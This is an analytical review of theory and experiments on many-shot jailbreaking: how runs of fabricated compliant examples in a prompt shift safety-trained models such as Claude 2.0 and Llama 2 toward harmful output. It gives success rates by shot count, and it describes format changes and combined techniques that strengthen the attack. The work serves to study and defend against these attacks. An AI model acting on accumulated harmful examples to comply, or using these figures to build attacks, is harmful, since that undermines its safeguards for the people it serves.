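Optimised prompts can be very short. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for strings of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a Wikipedia passage. They tested pre-trained models including Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. They found a string for the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time, and for the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest at least 85% of the time. Four prompt tokens were enough to make some tokens near the bottom of the ranking the most likely. They conclude that an output with a low prior likelihood may still be reachable. These results concern a single output token,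 which is much less than a lasting change of mode, so they don't give a length for the developer's problem either.

A developer who wants to set a safe limit on prompt length needs a necessary condition, meaning a length below which no prompt works. Bhargava and colleagues use parameter matrices to calculate a necessary condition for an output to be reachable, but they prove it only for one self-attention head, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. A language model has many heads across many layers, and deriving a minimum number of sentences for the whole model would take much more theory.

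### Measuring the terms in Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues had no natural way to extract a mode from a trained network, so they made stand-ins. They used a dataset by Perez and colleagues with 500 desirable and 500 undesirable statements for each of more than 100 behaviours. For a given behaviour, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on 450 of the undesirable statements, using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The copy then wrote one undesirable statement after another and stood in for the unwanted mode. The original model already behaved well, so they used it as the wanted mode.

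To estimate $\beta$, they sampled prompts of different lengths from the unwanted stand-in, drew 64 continuations of eight tokens each, and averaged the log-likelihood ratio. For agreeableness, the behaviour they report most fully, the divergence stayed between about 20 and 30 nats and the variance grew by no more than about 50 per sentence, so they put $\beta$ at about 20, $\beta'$ at about 30 and $\sigma^2$ at about 50. For a second behaviour, opposition to immigration, the divergence was about half as large. A sentence that provides 20 nats of evidence multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million.

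The theorems on system prompts and conversations use the divergence of the wanted mode from the unwanted one, over text generated by the wanted mode. Wolf and colleagues measured the divergence in the other direction, over text generated by the stand-in for the unwanted mode, so their value for $\beta'$ is not the one used in the theorems. The two values can differ a great deal.

They estimated the starting gap in another experiment, from the divergence between a stand-in for the unwanted mode and the whole chat model. On their analysis, this divergence starts at about $\ln(1/w)$ with no prompt, falls by $\beta$ with each prompt sentence written by the stand-in, and levels off at zero once the chat model writes exactly like the stand-in. They estimate $\ln(1/w)$ at 18 to 30 nats, which puts $w$ between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion.

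Finally, to see when the behaviour changed, they generated ten prompts from the stand-in, sampled 32 replies after each sentence of each prompt, and classified every reply by hand based on its first sentence. The replies were all still good after one sentence of prompt, and switched to bad after about three.

The separate estimates predict an earlier flip:

| | Gap of 18 nats | Gap of 30 nats |
|---|---|---|
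| Crossover length, gap divided by 20 | 0.9 sentences | 1.5 sentences |
| Length at which some prompt must work ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Length at which 90% of sampled prompts must work ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 5 | 5 |
| Observed flip | about 3 | about 3 |

Three sentences is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee that five are enough for sampled prompts. But it is two to three times the crossover length, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the totals are roughly normal, with a mean of 20 nats and a variance of 50 per sentence, then after two sentences 84% of prompts should have passed a gap of 30 nats, and 99% a gap of 18.

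Wolf and colleagues report a closer match. They fitted a straight line to the falling divergence, and the ratio of its starting height to its slope was 3, close to the observed prompt length. This is weak support because the prediction is hardly separate from the observation. When the chat model's divergence from a disagreeable stand-in reaches zero, the chat model is writing like the stand-in, so the two measurements would change together under almost any theory.

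The chat model may have used only part of the evidence, which would reconcile the numbers. Closing a gap of 18 to 30 nats in three sentences takes 6 to 10 nats per sentence, about a third to a half of 20. Two problems with the measurements could also account for the difference.

The evidence rate of 20 nats per sentence and the flip come from different stand-ins. The first stand-in separated its statements with line breaks, and the second used the markers that Llama 2 uses to open and close a user's turn. Wolf and colleagues chose line breaks for the first measurement because the chat model kept behaving well with them, and so could serve as the wanted mode. The prediction is the gap divided by the evidence rate, so it combines a gap from prompts that shifted the model with a rate from prompts that did not. The model's good behavior with line breaks is also awkward for the theory, because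 text that carries 20 nats per sentence should have flipped a model with a gap of 30, whatever separated the sentences.

The other problem is how they estimate $w$ from the curve. In an exact mixture, the model gives any text at least $w$ times the probability that the unwanted mode gives it, so the log ratio of the unwanted mode's probability to the model's never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$, however long the text is. The divergences at successive sentences add up to the average of that log ratio, so $\ln(1/w)$ must be at least the sum of the curve's heights. A straight line that starts at a height $H$ and reaches zero after three sentences has heights of $H$, $\tfrac{2}{3}H$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}H$, which sum to $2H$. On this reading, $\ln(1/w)$ is at least 36 to 60 nats.

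If the two modes never produced the same sentence, the curve would start at $\ln(1/w)$, but one sentence from the unwanted mode would identify that mode and the curve would fall to zero at once. Wolf and colleagues warn that their formula for the curve is an upper bound and may not be tight.

With a gap of 36 to 60 nats and 20 nats per sentence, the predicted crossover is 1.8 to 3 sentences, much nearer to the observed one. This improvement shouldn't count for much, because the gap now comes from the same curve whose end it is meant to predict, and the evidence rate still comes from the other stand-in. The same inequality rules out the line-break stand-in as a component with anything like the estimated weight. If its divergence from the chat model stayed at 20 nats per sentence for three sentences, its weight in that model could be no more than about one in $10^{26}$.

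They also tested a system prompt, which delayed the flip by about one sentence. With their measured values and a 10% chance of failure, the theorem adds 3.6 sentences even for a one-sentence system prompt. In this case, the theorem's sufficient length was well above what the adversary needed.

### Whether safety training raises the divergence

Wolf and colleagues repeated the curve experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B. The slope, which gave a $\beta$ of 1 to 2, was about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human ratings lowers the prior weight of bad behaviour but makes it more distinguishable.

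Training plausibly raises the evidence rate too, because a stricter wanted mode makes each bad sentence stronger evidence of the unwanted one. A larger starting gap increases the crossover length, while a higher evidence rate reduces it. If training made both five times larger, bad behaviour would become far rarer in ordinary use, but the number of examples needed to bring it out would not change.

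The measurement behind the conjecture is shaky. The chat model's prompts used turn markers, while the base model's used line breaks because the markers mean nothing to it, so the comparison changes the prompt format as well as the training. The slope is also an unreliable estimate of the divergence between modes, because a curve that starts lower and reaches zero after the same number of sentences has a smaller slope, whatever the modes are like. And the base model began producing bad statements after a single sentence, sooner than the chat model did. Wolf and colleagues describe its decline as smoother, and not necessarily slower, and they leave the conjecture open.

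They also suggest that it may explain why, in Perez and colleagues' tests, more preference training made some undesirable behaviours more common. Those tests typically quote a statement and ask whether the model would say it. With so little context, a lower prior weight on the unwanted mode should make bad answers rarer, so the explanation works only if the quoted statement is strong evidence for that mode.

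The more recent *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that alignment training pushed safe and harmful prompts further apart in the internal states of Qwen-7B, and cites earlier work in which greater separation went with greater robustness. This need not conflict with a larger $\beta$ making a model fragile, because $\beta$ measures the difference between two ways of writing, while separation is the distance between the model's internal states for two kinds of request. A large separation makes it easier for the model to treat those requests differently. Training could well increase both quantities.

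### Where the mixture could fail

The main theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of bad behaviour. A program that ignored its prompt and wrote a bad sentence one time in a hundred would have that probability, but no prompt could make it worse, however different its bad sentences were from its good ones. The theorem doesn't cover this program, because no split of its output produces a mode that stays bad from one sentence to the next. In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues state the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework", and that qualification matters because it excludes programs like this one.

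The assumption that one mode writes the whole text is also unrealistic. Novels switch between speakers, and web pages put an article above a comment section. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the writer switching to the other mode at each sentence. The probability of the unwanted mode in the next sentence then cannot fall below one in 1,000, and the gap cannot exceed 6.9 nats. Lengthening the system prompt would soon stop adding protection, contrary to the linear term in the theorem. The adversary's evidence would level off in the same way, so a long run of bad examples would be no harder to reverse than a moderate one.

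Wolf and colleagues relax one assumption by letting the evidence per sentence shrink as the prompt grows, in proportion to $n^{-\eta}$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The total evidence then grows roughly as $n^{1-\eta}$, which has no upper limit, so a long enough prompt still works. The required length grows as the gap raised to the power $1/(1-\eta)$. If $\eta$ is one half, for example, doubling the gap quadruples the length. If the evidence shrank so quickly that the total levelled off, some gaps would never close.

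Their direct evidence for two components comes from the model's internal state. For 100 behaviours, they trained a simple classifier on that state to tell desirable from undesirable statements, and it averaged about 95% accuracy in both LLaMA 7B and 13B. This is good evidence that the network distinguishes the two kinds of statement when it reads them. They derive a mixture mathematically from such clusters of internal states, but the derivation splits the probabilities for only a single next token. The theorem needs components that generate whole texts, and the single-token split doesn't imply that they exist.

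Zhang and colleagues list this framework among those without direct empirical validation in realistic settings. That is a little harsh given the experiments on Llama 2, but those experiments used stand-ins for the true components and measured prompt lengths for only two behaviours, both of which a model can express in a one-sentence opinion. Helping with a dangerous request takes a longer answer, and safety training targets it much more directly, so its $w$ and $\beta$ could be very different.

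A proof that doesn't use modes supports the general conclusion that some prompt will always work. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept (what it asks about) and a query (how it asks), and let the adversary change only the query. They treat the model's output as a long passage, whereas earlier theory considered single sentences. Their key assumption is that harmful passages remain possible after safety training. They cite experiments in which researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models by changing only the sampling settings. From this assumption they derive a lower bound on the adversary's chance of success. The bound doesn't involve prompt length, so a developer can't use it to work out how many examples a model will withstand.

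Wolf and colleagues' results all assume that the network's internal workings are left alone after training. A developer can also steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal state as it runs. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that, under the conditions of its framework, steering can guarantee good behaviour. However, steering also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Alignment increases linearly with the size of the vector and helpfulness decreases quadratically, so a small vector gives the most alignment for each unit of helpfulness lost.

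## What the many-shot experiments measured

Three sentences in the prompt were enough to change the opinions Llama 2 expressed. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used prompts with hundreds of examples to study behaviour that developers train models much harder to avoid, such as helping with weapons or disinformation. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model do something its developer trained it to refuse. A many-shot prompt contains an invented conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, followed by the request the adversary wants answered. Each request in that conversation, with its answer, is one "shot".

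Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model Anthropic released in 2023. A different model, with no harmlessness training, wrote the answers in the prompts, so the text did not come from the target model's own unwanted mode. The average evidence per example therefore may not have equalled $D$.

### How often the prompts worked

Anil and colleagues used three test sets. The first contained harmful requests in four categories, the second contained yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and the third contained 568 harmless questions, where the unwanted behaviour was an insulting reply. They prompted Claude 2.0 to classify responses to the harmful requests as refusals or harmful answers, and its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples.

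These are the percentages of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

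Anil and colleagues summarise their results on Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack fails with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" overstates the result for harmful requests, since the model still refused between 27% and 61% of them at 205 shots. The description fits the other test sets better. For example, the rate of insulting replies passed 50% at about 8 shots and 90% at 256.

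The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per shot, and the rate of harmful answers had not levelled off at that length. GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens would hold about 2,700 shots of that size, so the experiment covered only a small part of the range of prompt lengths an adversary can now use.

Five models answered the psychopathy questions: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 shots were enough for all five to give the unwanted answers almost every time. The models came from four developers and needed strikingly similar numbers of shots, but giving a one-word answer about personality is a much smaller departure from intended behavior than giving instructions for a crime.

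A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best technique that HarmBench's creators had tried on this model reached 2%.

### Why success rates are not enough

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each one probably comes from 256 requests. If none of them succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% or as low as one in a billion. A developer therefore can't tell from the top row whether four examples did nothing or already closed half of the starting gap.

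Anil and colleagues also tracked the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer written in advance, because this measure detects changes that samples would miss. It takes little compute, since a model processing a long prompt computes a probability for every answer in it, given only the text before that answer. One prompt with 100 shots therefore provides 100 measurements at different lengths.

Anil and colleagues add up the negative log-likelihoods of all the tokens in the answer, so their measure depends on the exact wording. This weakness matters for the theory of modes. For harmful requests, the averages lie roughly between 400 and 560 nats for prompts of 1 to 64 shots. At 400 nats, the particular answer has a probability of about one in $10^{174}$. Yet at 64 shots, Claude 2.0 gave some harmful answer to between 14% and 37% of the requests. Both figures can be true because the same harmful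 content can be worded in a vast number of ways.

So when the total falls, the model may be refusing less, or it may only be getting better at predicting the length and style of the example answers. In an exact two-mode mixture, a change of mode can lower the total by at most about $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the new mode's prior weight, so a fall of 50 nats from this cause alone would require $w$ to be below $10^{-21}$. Much of the decline on the long answers is therefore probably due to the model learning their style.

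The yes-or-no questions are a much cleaner test. A one-word answer has hardly any wording to learn, so the negative log-likelihood almost directly measures how probable the unwanted choice is.

### The fitted law

On all three test sets, the average negative log-likelihood after $n$ shots followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n\text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-p} + K$$

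$K$ is the floor that the curve approaches as the number of shots grows. $C$ is the height above that floor after one shot. (The formula is infinite at $n = 0$, although Anil and colleagues treat $C$ as a measure of the model's behaviour with no examples.) Each doubling of the shots multiplies the height above the floor by $2^{-p}$, so the exponent $p$ gives the speed of learning. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, with intercept $\ln C$ and slope $-p$.

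To find how many shots bring the negative log-likelihood down to some target $T$, solve for $n$:

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{T-K}\right)^{1/p}$$

Doubling $C$ therefore multiplies the required number of shots by $2^{1/p}$. Suppose the answer is one word, the floor is zero and the target is a 50% probability, so $T = 0.69$. After one shot, the unwanted answer has a probability of 1.8% if $C = 4$ and 0.03% if $C = 8$.

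| Exponent $p$ | Shots needed, $C = 4$ | Shots needed, $C = 8$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 133 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1,110 | 17,700 | 16 |

The exponents here are illustrative because Anil and colleagues plot their curves without listing the fitted values. Their curves for harmful requests are very shallow. The total stays between roughly 400 and 560 nats while the number of shots increases 64-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.1 at most if the floor is zero.

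Raising the starting point $C$ helps a developer more under this law than under the simple Bayesian account, where doubling the starting gap only doubles the crossover length. With an exponent of 0.25, doubling $C$ multiplies the required number of shots by 16, which could push it beyond any current context window. An adversary who halves $C$ reduces the number by the same factor. When Anil and colleagues gave models more safety training, $C$ rose but $p$ hardly changed, so a long enough prompt would still work.

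They also fitted a modified law that stays finite when there are no examples:

$$C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-p} + K$$

This curve is nearly flat until $n$ approaches $n_c$, then follows a power law. It fit the psychopathy results well even with few shots. The paper acknowledges that it may fit better simply because it has one more adjustable parameter.

### What moves the curve

Larger models needed fewer shots. Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and found larger exponents in the larger models. This is consistent with the finding that larger pre-trained models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update. The result is awkward for developers because customers pay partly for a model's ability to learn quickly from a prompt.

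The pattern isn't universal. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a single exponent fit every size on two ordinary tests, one of common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, and only the floor changed with size. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so it would be rash to predict a new model's exponent from its size.

Anil and colleagues also varied the prompt format on the insult questions by changing how it labelled the two speakers. All three variants shifted the intercept substantially and left the slope about the same. In terms of modes, the new labels changed the starting log-odds but barely changed the evidence from each example. The variants seem to have made the attack more effective, and Anil and colleagues suggest that safety training had mainly covered the usual format.

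By contrast, Wolf and colleagues shifted Llama 2 with the usual turn markers but not with line breaks. An unfamiliar format may therefore not always help the adversary, though their prompts also differed in other ways.

Format mattered in both studies, so a crossover length measured with one layout may be wrong for another, even with the same examples.

Adding another jailbreak technique could also shorten the prompt needed. A technique that used ordinary wording raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt length tested. An optimised string of characters made harmful answers far more probable when the prompt had no examples, but had much less effect in long prompts. Anil and colleagues suspect that the string's effect depended on its position in the text. When they optimised strings for prompts that already had ten examples, the effect no longer varied strongly with the number of examples.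 On HarmBench, combining techniques raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

### The tail of the curve

The power law conflicts with the simplest Bayesian account. Suppose the two modes are fixed, and give the unwanted answer to a yes-or-no question with probabilities $q_-$ and $q_+$. Once the log-odds $L_n$ are well above zero, the negative log-likelihood exceeds its floor, $-\ln q_-$, by about

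$$\left(1-\frac{q_+}{q_-}\right)e^{-L_n}$$

If each example adds the same average amount to $L_n$, this excess shrinks by roughly a constant factor with every example, so the approach to the floor is exponential. Under a power law, the excess shrinks by a constant factor only each time the number of examples doubles.

Exponential and power-law decay soon give very different values. Suppose the excess is 0.10 nats at 32 examples and 0.05 at 64. At 256 examples, it would be 0.0008 if the decay were exponential and 0.0125, sixteen times higher, if it followed a power law.

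On log-log axes, the curves for the personality questions settled into straight lines over a range in which the negative log-likelihood fell by several orders of magnitude. An exponential approach to a floor of zero would instead bend downward more and more steeply. Two fixed modes with a constant evidence rate can't produce straight lines over that range.

The success rates also suggest that later shots shift the model less than earlier ones. If we assume for simplicity that the unwanted mode always answers a harmful request and the wanted mode never does, the log-odds of a harmful answer equal the log-odds of the unwanted mode. For deceptive requests, these log-odds rose from −2.8 at 16 shots to −1.5 at 32, or 0.08 nats per shot. At that rate, the model would reach even odds at about 51 shots and refuse only about 4 requests in a million at 205. It actually reached even odds at about 128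 shots and still refused 27% of requests at 205.

Between 64 and 128 shots, the rate was 0.009 nats per shot. Averaging could explain part of this slowing. Some requests may cross over at 20 shots and others at 500, which would make the average rise gradually even if each request crossed over abruptly. Whatever the reason, results from the first few dozen shots are a poor guide to how many shots a reliable attack needs.

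The slow tail also appears outside harmful behaviour. Anil and colleagues found power laws on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, so safety training is unlikely to be the cause of the tail.

The fits give strong evidence against an exponential tail, but much weaker evidence for an exact power law over some other slow decline. The experiments covered only about two orders of magnitude in the number of shots, and Anil and colleagues give no error bars. Arora and colleagues found that several different laws fit complete curves almost equally well. A slow tail also doesn't count against Bayesian updating in general, which could produce one if the rate of evidence falls as the prompt grows or if there are many possible modes.

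### Newer models

Developers have published very little about how current frontier models respond to many-shot prompts. The most useful figure comes from the system card, or testing report, that Anthropic issued with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In an evaluation drawn from Anil and colleagues' work, the model complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice in many-shot prompts, almost exactly the same share as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3.

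That suggests little progress between those models on this test. The card does not give the number of shots, so the 25% can't be placed on a curve or compared with the rates for Claude 2.0. The success rate could also stay constant while both the starting gap and the evidence rate changed. Anthropic calls the weakness concerning but notes that it also has safeguards outside the model against the most serious misuse.

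*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) shows that many-shot attacks still worked on later models, including both open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and models available only through a developer's interface. The attacks worked well enough for an added defence to reduce their success substantially. The more harmful examples the prompt contained, the further the models' internal representation of the final request drifted from the region associated with refusal, which is at least consistent with gradual accumulation of evidence.

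In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly worse at resisting harmful system prompts and prefilling, in which the adversary writes the opening of the model's reply. Like many-shot prompts, both attacks put unwanted text into the context, but neither requires a long run of examples.

Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-request attacks with attacks over several turns. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. These increases don't measure how quickly adversarial context shifts a model, because over several turns an adversary can change tactics after each refusal and gets more than one chance to succeed. The model's own replies, including its refusals, also enter the context.

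Results for complete products are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which runs behind separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. This is encouraging for the product's safety, but it doesn't show how many examples the model would withstand without the classifiers.

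## Why each further example counts for less

If every example added the same amount of evidence, Claude 2.0 would have refused almost no deceptive requests after 205 examples, but it still refused 27% of them. The theory can predict crossover lengths only if later examples count for less than earlier ones. Depending on how fast their value falls, the number of examples required can rise from dozens to thousands.

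### Evidence with a discount

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues give the most explicit formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. It covers two ways of shifting a model. An experimenter can add examples to the prompt, or can use activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state at one layer while it runs. To find the vector, they record the internal state for questions followed by the unwanted answer and for questions followed by the normal one, then subtract the second average from the first. The log-odds of the unwanted mode after $N$ examples are

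$$L = a\,m + b + g\,N^{1-t}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the added vector, and $a$ converts it to nats. The log-odds with no examples and no steering are $b$, so the starting gap is $-b$. The first example contributes $g$, and the discount exponent $t$ sets how quickly the contributions of later examples shrink. Every example adds $g$ if $t$ is zero, while their total contribution grows as the square root of $N$ if $t$ is one half.

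Setting $L$ to zero gives the crossover length:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{g}\right]^{1/(1-t)}$$

In this account, steering changes the starting log-odds but not the evidence that the examples add. A vector that points away from the unwanted mode lowers the log-odds of that mode by the same number of nats, regardless of prompt length.

The discount itself is an assumption. Bigelow and colleagues start by counting the examples that contradict each mode. Every example in their prompts agrees with the unwanted mode, so before any discount the evidence is proportional to $N$. They then borrow a correction from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which applied it to learning during training. Following the power laws that other researchers had seen in practice, they suppose that the model's excess loss on the $n$-th example is $A\,n^{-t}$. Adding this up over the prompt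 gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-t} \approx \frac{A}{1-t}\,N^{1-t}$$

and they use this total, with $g = A/(1-t)$, in place of $N$. The formula therefore describes diminishing returns without explaining them.

### What the tests varied

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They chose these sets partly because models adopt the unwanted answers within 128 examples. For each of 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples, they sampled 100 prompts and averaged the probability of the unwanted answer. Repeating this at 29 steering strengths gave 725 averages for each model and question set. They then fitted the formula's four constants to these averages.

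They then left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, refitted the formula, and predicted the missing results. These are the correlations between prediction and observation:

| Model | Probability of the unwanted answer | Crossover length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also worked well for Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although that model took on the unwanted traits after only a few examples. The formula worked less well for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, with a correlation of 0.87.

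These numbers are a good test of one half of the formula, because steering changes the starting gap while the examples stay the same. The crossover length changed much as the formula predicts, but only for moderate steering. With a large enough steering vector, the answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The other half, the evidence rate, is untested. Bigelow and colleagues fitted $g$ to the behaviour they wanted to predict instead of computing it from a measured divergence between the modes, so their results don't show that a more distinguishable mode needs fewer examples. Their closest evidence is from narcissism, which had a later crossover than the other traits and responded less to steering. They suggest that its examples carry a weaker signal, but their only evidence for this is the slow response.

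The high correlations are also limited evidence for the formula. The missing results lay between steering strengths used in the fit, at prompt lengths also used in the fit, so most smooth curves would have predicted them well. The formula was not tested on predicting the effect of 128 examples from the first 20, which is the prediction a developer would want. Correlation also doesn't detect errors of scale, so it would still be perfect if every predicted crossover length were double the true one.

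### The count with a discount

In the earlier worked example, with a starting gap of 13.8 nats, the crossover took about 8 examples for the distant modes and 41 for the close ones. Suppose, for illustration, that $g$ equals the divergence $D$ in each case and that $t$ is one half. The number of examples needed is then squared (before rounding), so 8 becomes about 62 and 41 becomes about 1,660.

The result is very sensitive to $t$:

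| Discount exponent $t$ | Distant modes ($D = 1.76$) | Close modes ($D = 0.34$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 483 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 1,660 |
| 0.6 | 173 | 10,600 |

In general, the length is the ratio of the starting gap to $g$, raised to the power $1/(1-t)$, so increasing the ratio increases the length by a larger factor. Wolf and colleagues reached the same power when they let the evidence per sentence shrink in their theorem. Making the unwanted mode a thousand times rarer multiplies the starting gap by 1.5. If $t$ is one half, the length grows by a factor of 2.25, from 62 to 139 examples for distant modes and from 1,660 to about 3,740 for close ones. GPT-6 Astra's input limit is about 2,700 examples of the size Anil and colleagues used, so training that made the mode this much rarer would put the crossover out of reach for close modes.

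Mistakes are magnified in the same way. Suppose a developer measures the evidence from the first four examples, finds an average of 0.88 nats each, and divides the gap by that figure. The developer would predict a crossover at 16 examples, when the true crossover is at 62. The prediction is too low because the evidence per example shrinks, and by the 62nd example each new one adds only 0.11 nats.

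Past the crossover, the formula diverges from the power law that inspired it. At four times the crossover length, the square root has doubled and the log-odds are +13.8. The formula equates the unwanted answer with the unwanted mode, so the chance of a normal answer is one in a million. Under a power law with an exponent of one half and a floor of zero, the chance of a normal one-word answer at that length would still be 29%. The log-odds would have to grow only as the logarithm of $N$ to produce a true power law in the tail.

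So the formula could correctly predict where behaviour flips but badly misestimate how many examples a reliable attack needs. Fitting it to probabilities would hardly reveal this error, because 99.9% and 99.9999% are almost the same on that scale.

### A constant rate fits almost as well

Arora and colleagues keep the evidence rate constant. If the unwanted and wanted modes give a certain answer with probabilities $q_-$ and $q_+$, their law for its probability after $n$ examples is

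$$\frac{w\,q_-^{Kn+1} + (1-w)\,q_+^{Kn+1}}{w\,q_-^{Kn} + (1-w)\,q_+^{Kn}}$$

The powers $Kn$ update the two modes' shares, and the extra 1 makes the prediction. An ideal reader of identical examples would have an efficiency $K$ of 1. For the three personality traits tested on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fitted values were between 0.026 and 0.067. At those values, 15 to 39 examples shift the shares as much as one example would with a $K$ of 1. But the evidence rate is the product of $K$ and $\ln(q_-/q_+)$, so a fit can make one smaller and the other larger without changing the rate. A low $K$ may only mean that the fitted $q_+$ is too small, which makes the logarithm too large.

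When predicting the small models' curves from the first 5%, the law had a lower error than its rivals for all five network depths. Given the first 10% or 20%, it had the lowest error only for the two shallowest networks. Its lead also depended on Arora and colleagues reducing the number of parameters by making some of the probabilities equal. Without that step, the law's error rose from 0.049 to 0.182, worse than any of the alternatives. Some of its advantage should therefore be credited to having fewer constants to fit.

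On real models, the laws fit about equally well. Arora and colleagues fitted complete curves for seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average normalised error was 0.160 for a logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. The logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but most of the differences between laws were not. Errors varied widely between tasks. On the personality questions, they were as low as 1% of the average probability. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the kind the developer's question is mainly about, the Bayesian law's error ranged from 19% to more than 100%, and the other laws did about as badly.

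The personality results are weak evidence of a falling rate. The Bayesian law had the lowest error in only one of the 21 combinations of model and trait, though the two strongest rivals had more constants to fit. But its errors for Llama 3.1 8B were only about 2%, on the same three "dark" traits for which Bigelow and colleagues fitted a discount to the same model. On traits that flip this quickly, a constant rate and a falling one give nearly the same curve, but their predictions differ greatly for a behaviour that takes hundreds or thousands of examples.

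### Where the discount could come from

One possible cause is that the examples are redundant, as pasted copies of a single example would be. Independent examples are never redundant in this way when there are two fixed modes, but they become redundant if the reader is also learning how often each kind of writer misbehaves.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) scores models against an ideal Bayesian reader who starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After $n$ heads and no tails, that reader gives heads a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip. The log-odds of heads are $\ln(n+1)$, so going from 100 heads to 200 adds about as much as going from 10 to 20. The probability of tails is $1/(n+2)$, which for large $n$ falls as a power law with an exponent of 1. Exact Bayesian updating can therefore produce strongly diminishing returns.

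Uncertainty about rates also weakens the link between the starting probability and the crossover length. Suppose two ideal readers both start by giving a bad answer a probability of one in a million. The first thinks almost no writers ever give bad answers, but the very few who do give them often, so one bad answer is enough to bring this reader to even odds. The second thinks all writers give bad answers at roughly the same tiny rate, and needs about a million to reach even odds. A developer who measured only the starting probability could not tell these readers apart.

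*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) makes the related point that training documents that repeat each other's meaning supply fewer independent signals than their number suggests. It uses this to derive a correction to the usual learning curves. The analogy with prompts is reasonable, but training and reading a prompt are different processes, so the correction doesn't give a value for $t$.

The network may also fail to use some of the evidence in the prompt. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) compared networks with an optimal estimator in simplified settings. The networks were about as efficient as the estimator at first but fell well behind in long contexts. They use information theory to argue that this loss of efficiency is inherent to in-context learning. If so, each further example would still count for somewhat less even in a prompt whose examples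 had nothing in common except the unwanted behaviour.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that earlier examples can also lose weight as new ones arrive. They showed models sequences of 100 coin flips whose bias switched halfway from 75% heads to 25%. The models' forecasts followed Bayes' rule fairly well if each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by a constant factor. The fitted factor ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A factor of 0.91 is equivalent to using only about the last 11 flips, and 0.31 to using only the last one or two.

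Forgetting of this kind can't be the main reason for diminishing returns in many-shot prompts. If old examples faded that fast and the starting gap did not, 200 examples could never have more effect than about 11 unfaded ones. Yet Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising at 205 examples. Discarding old flips was also useful in the coin test, because they became misleading once the coin's bias changed. Discarding early examples has no such benefit when all the examples in a prompt are consistent.

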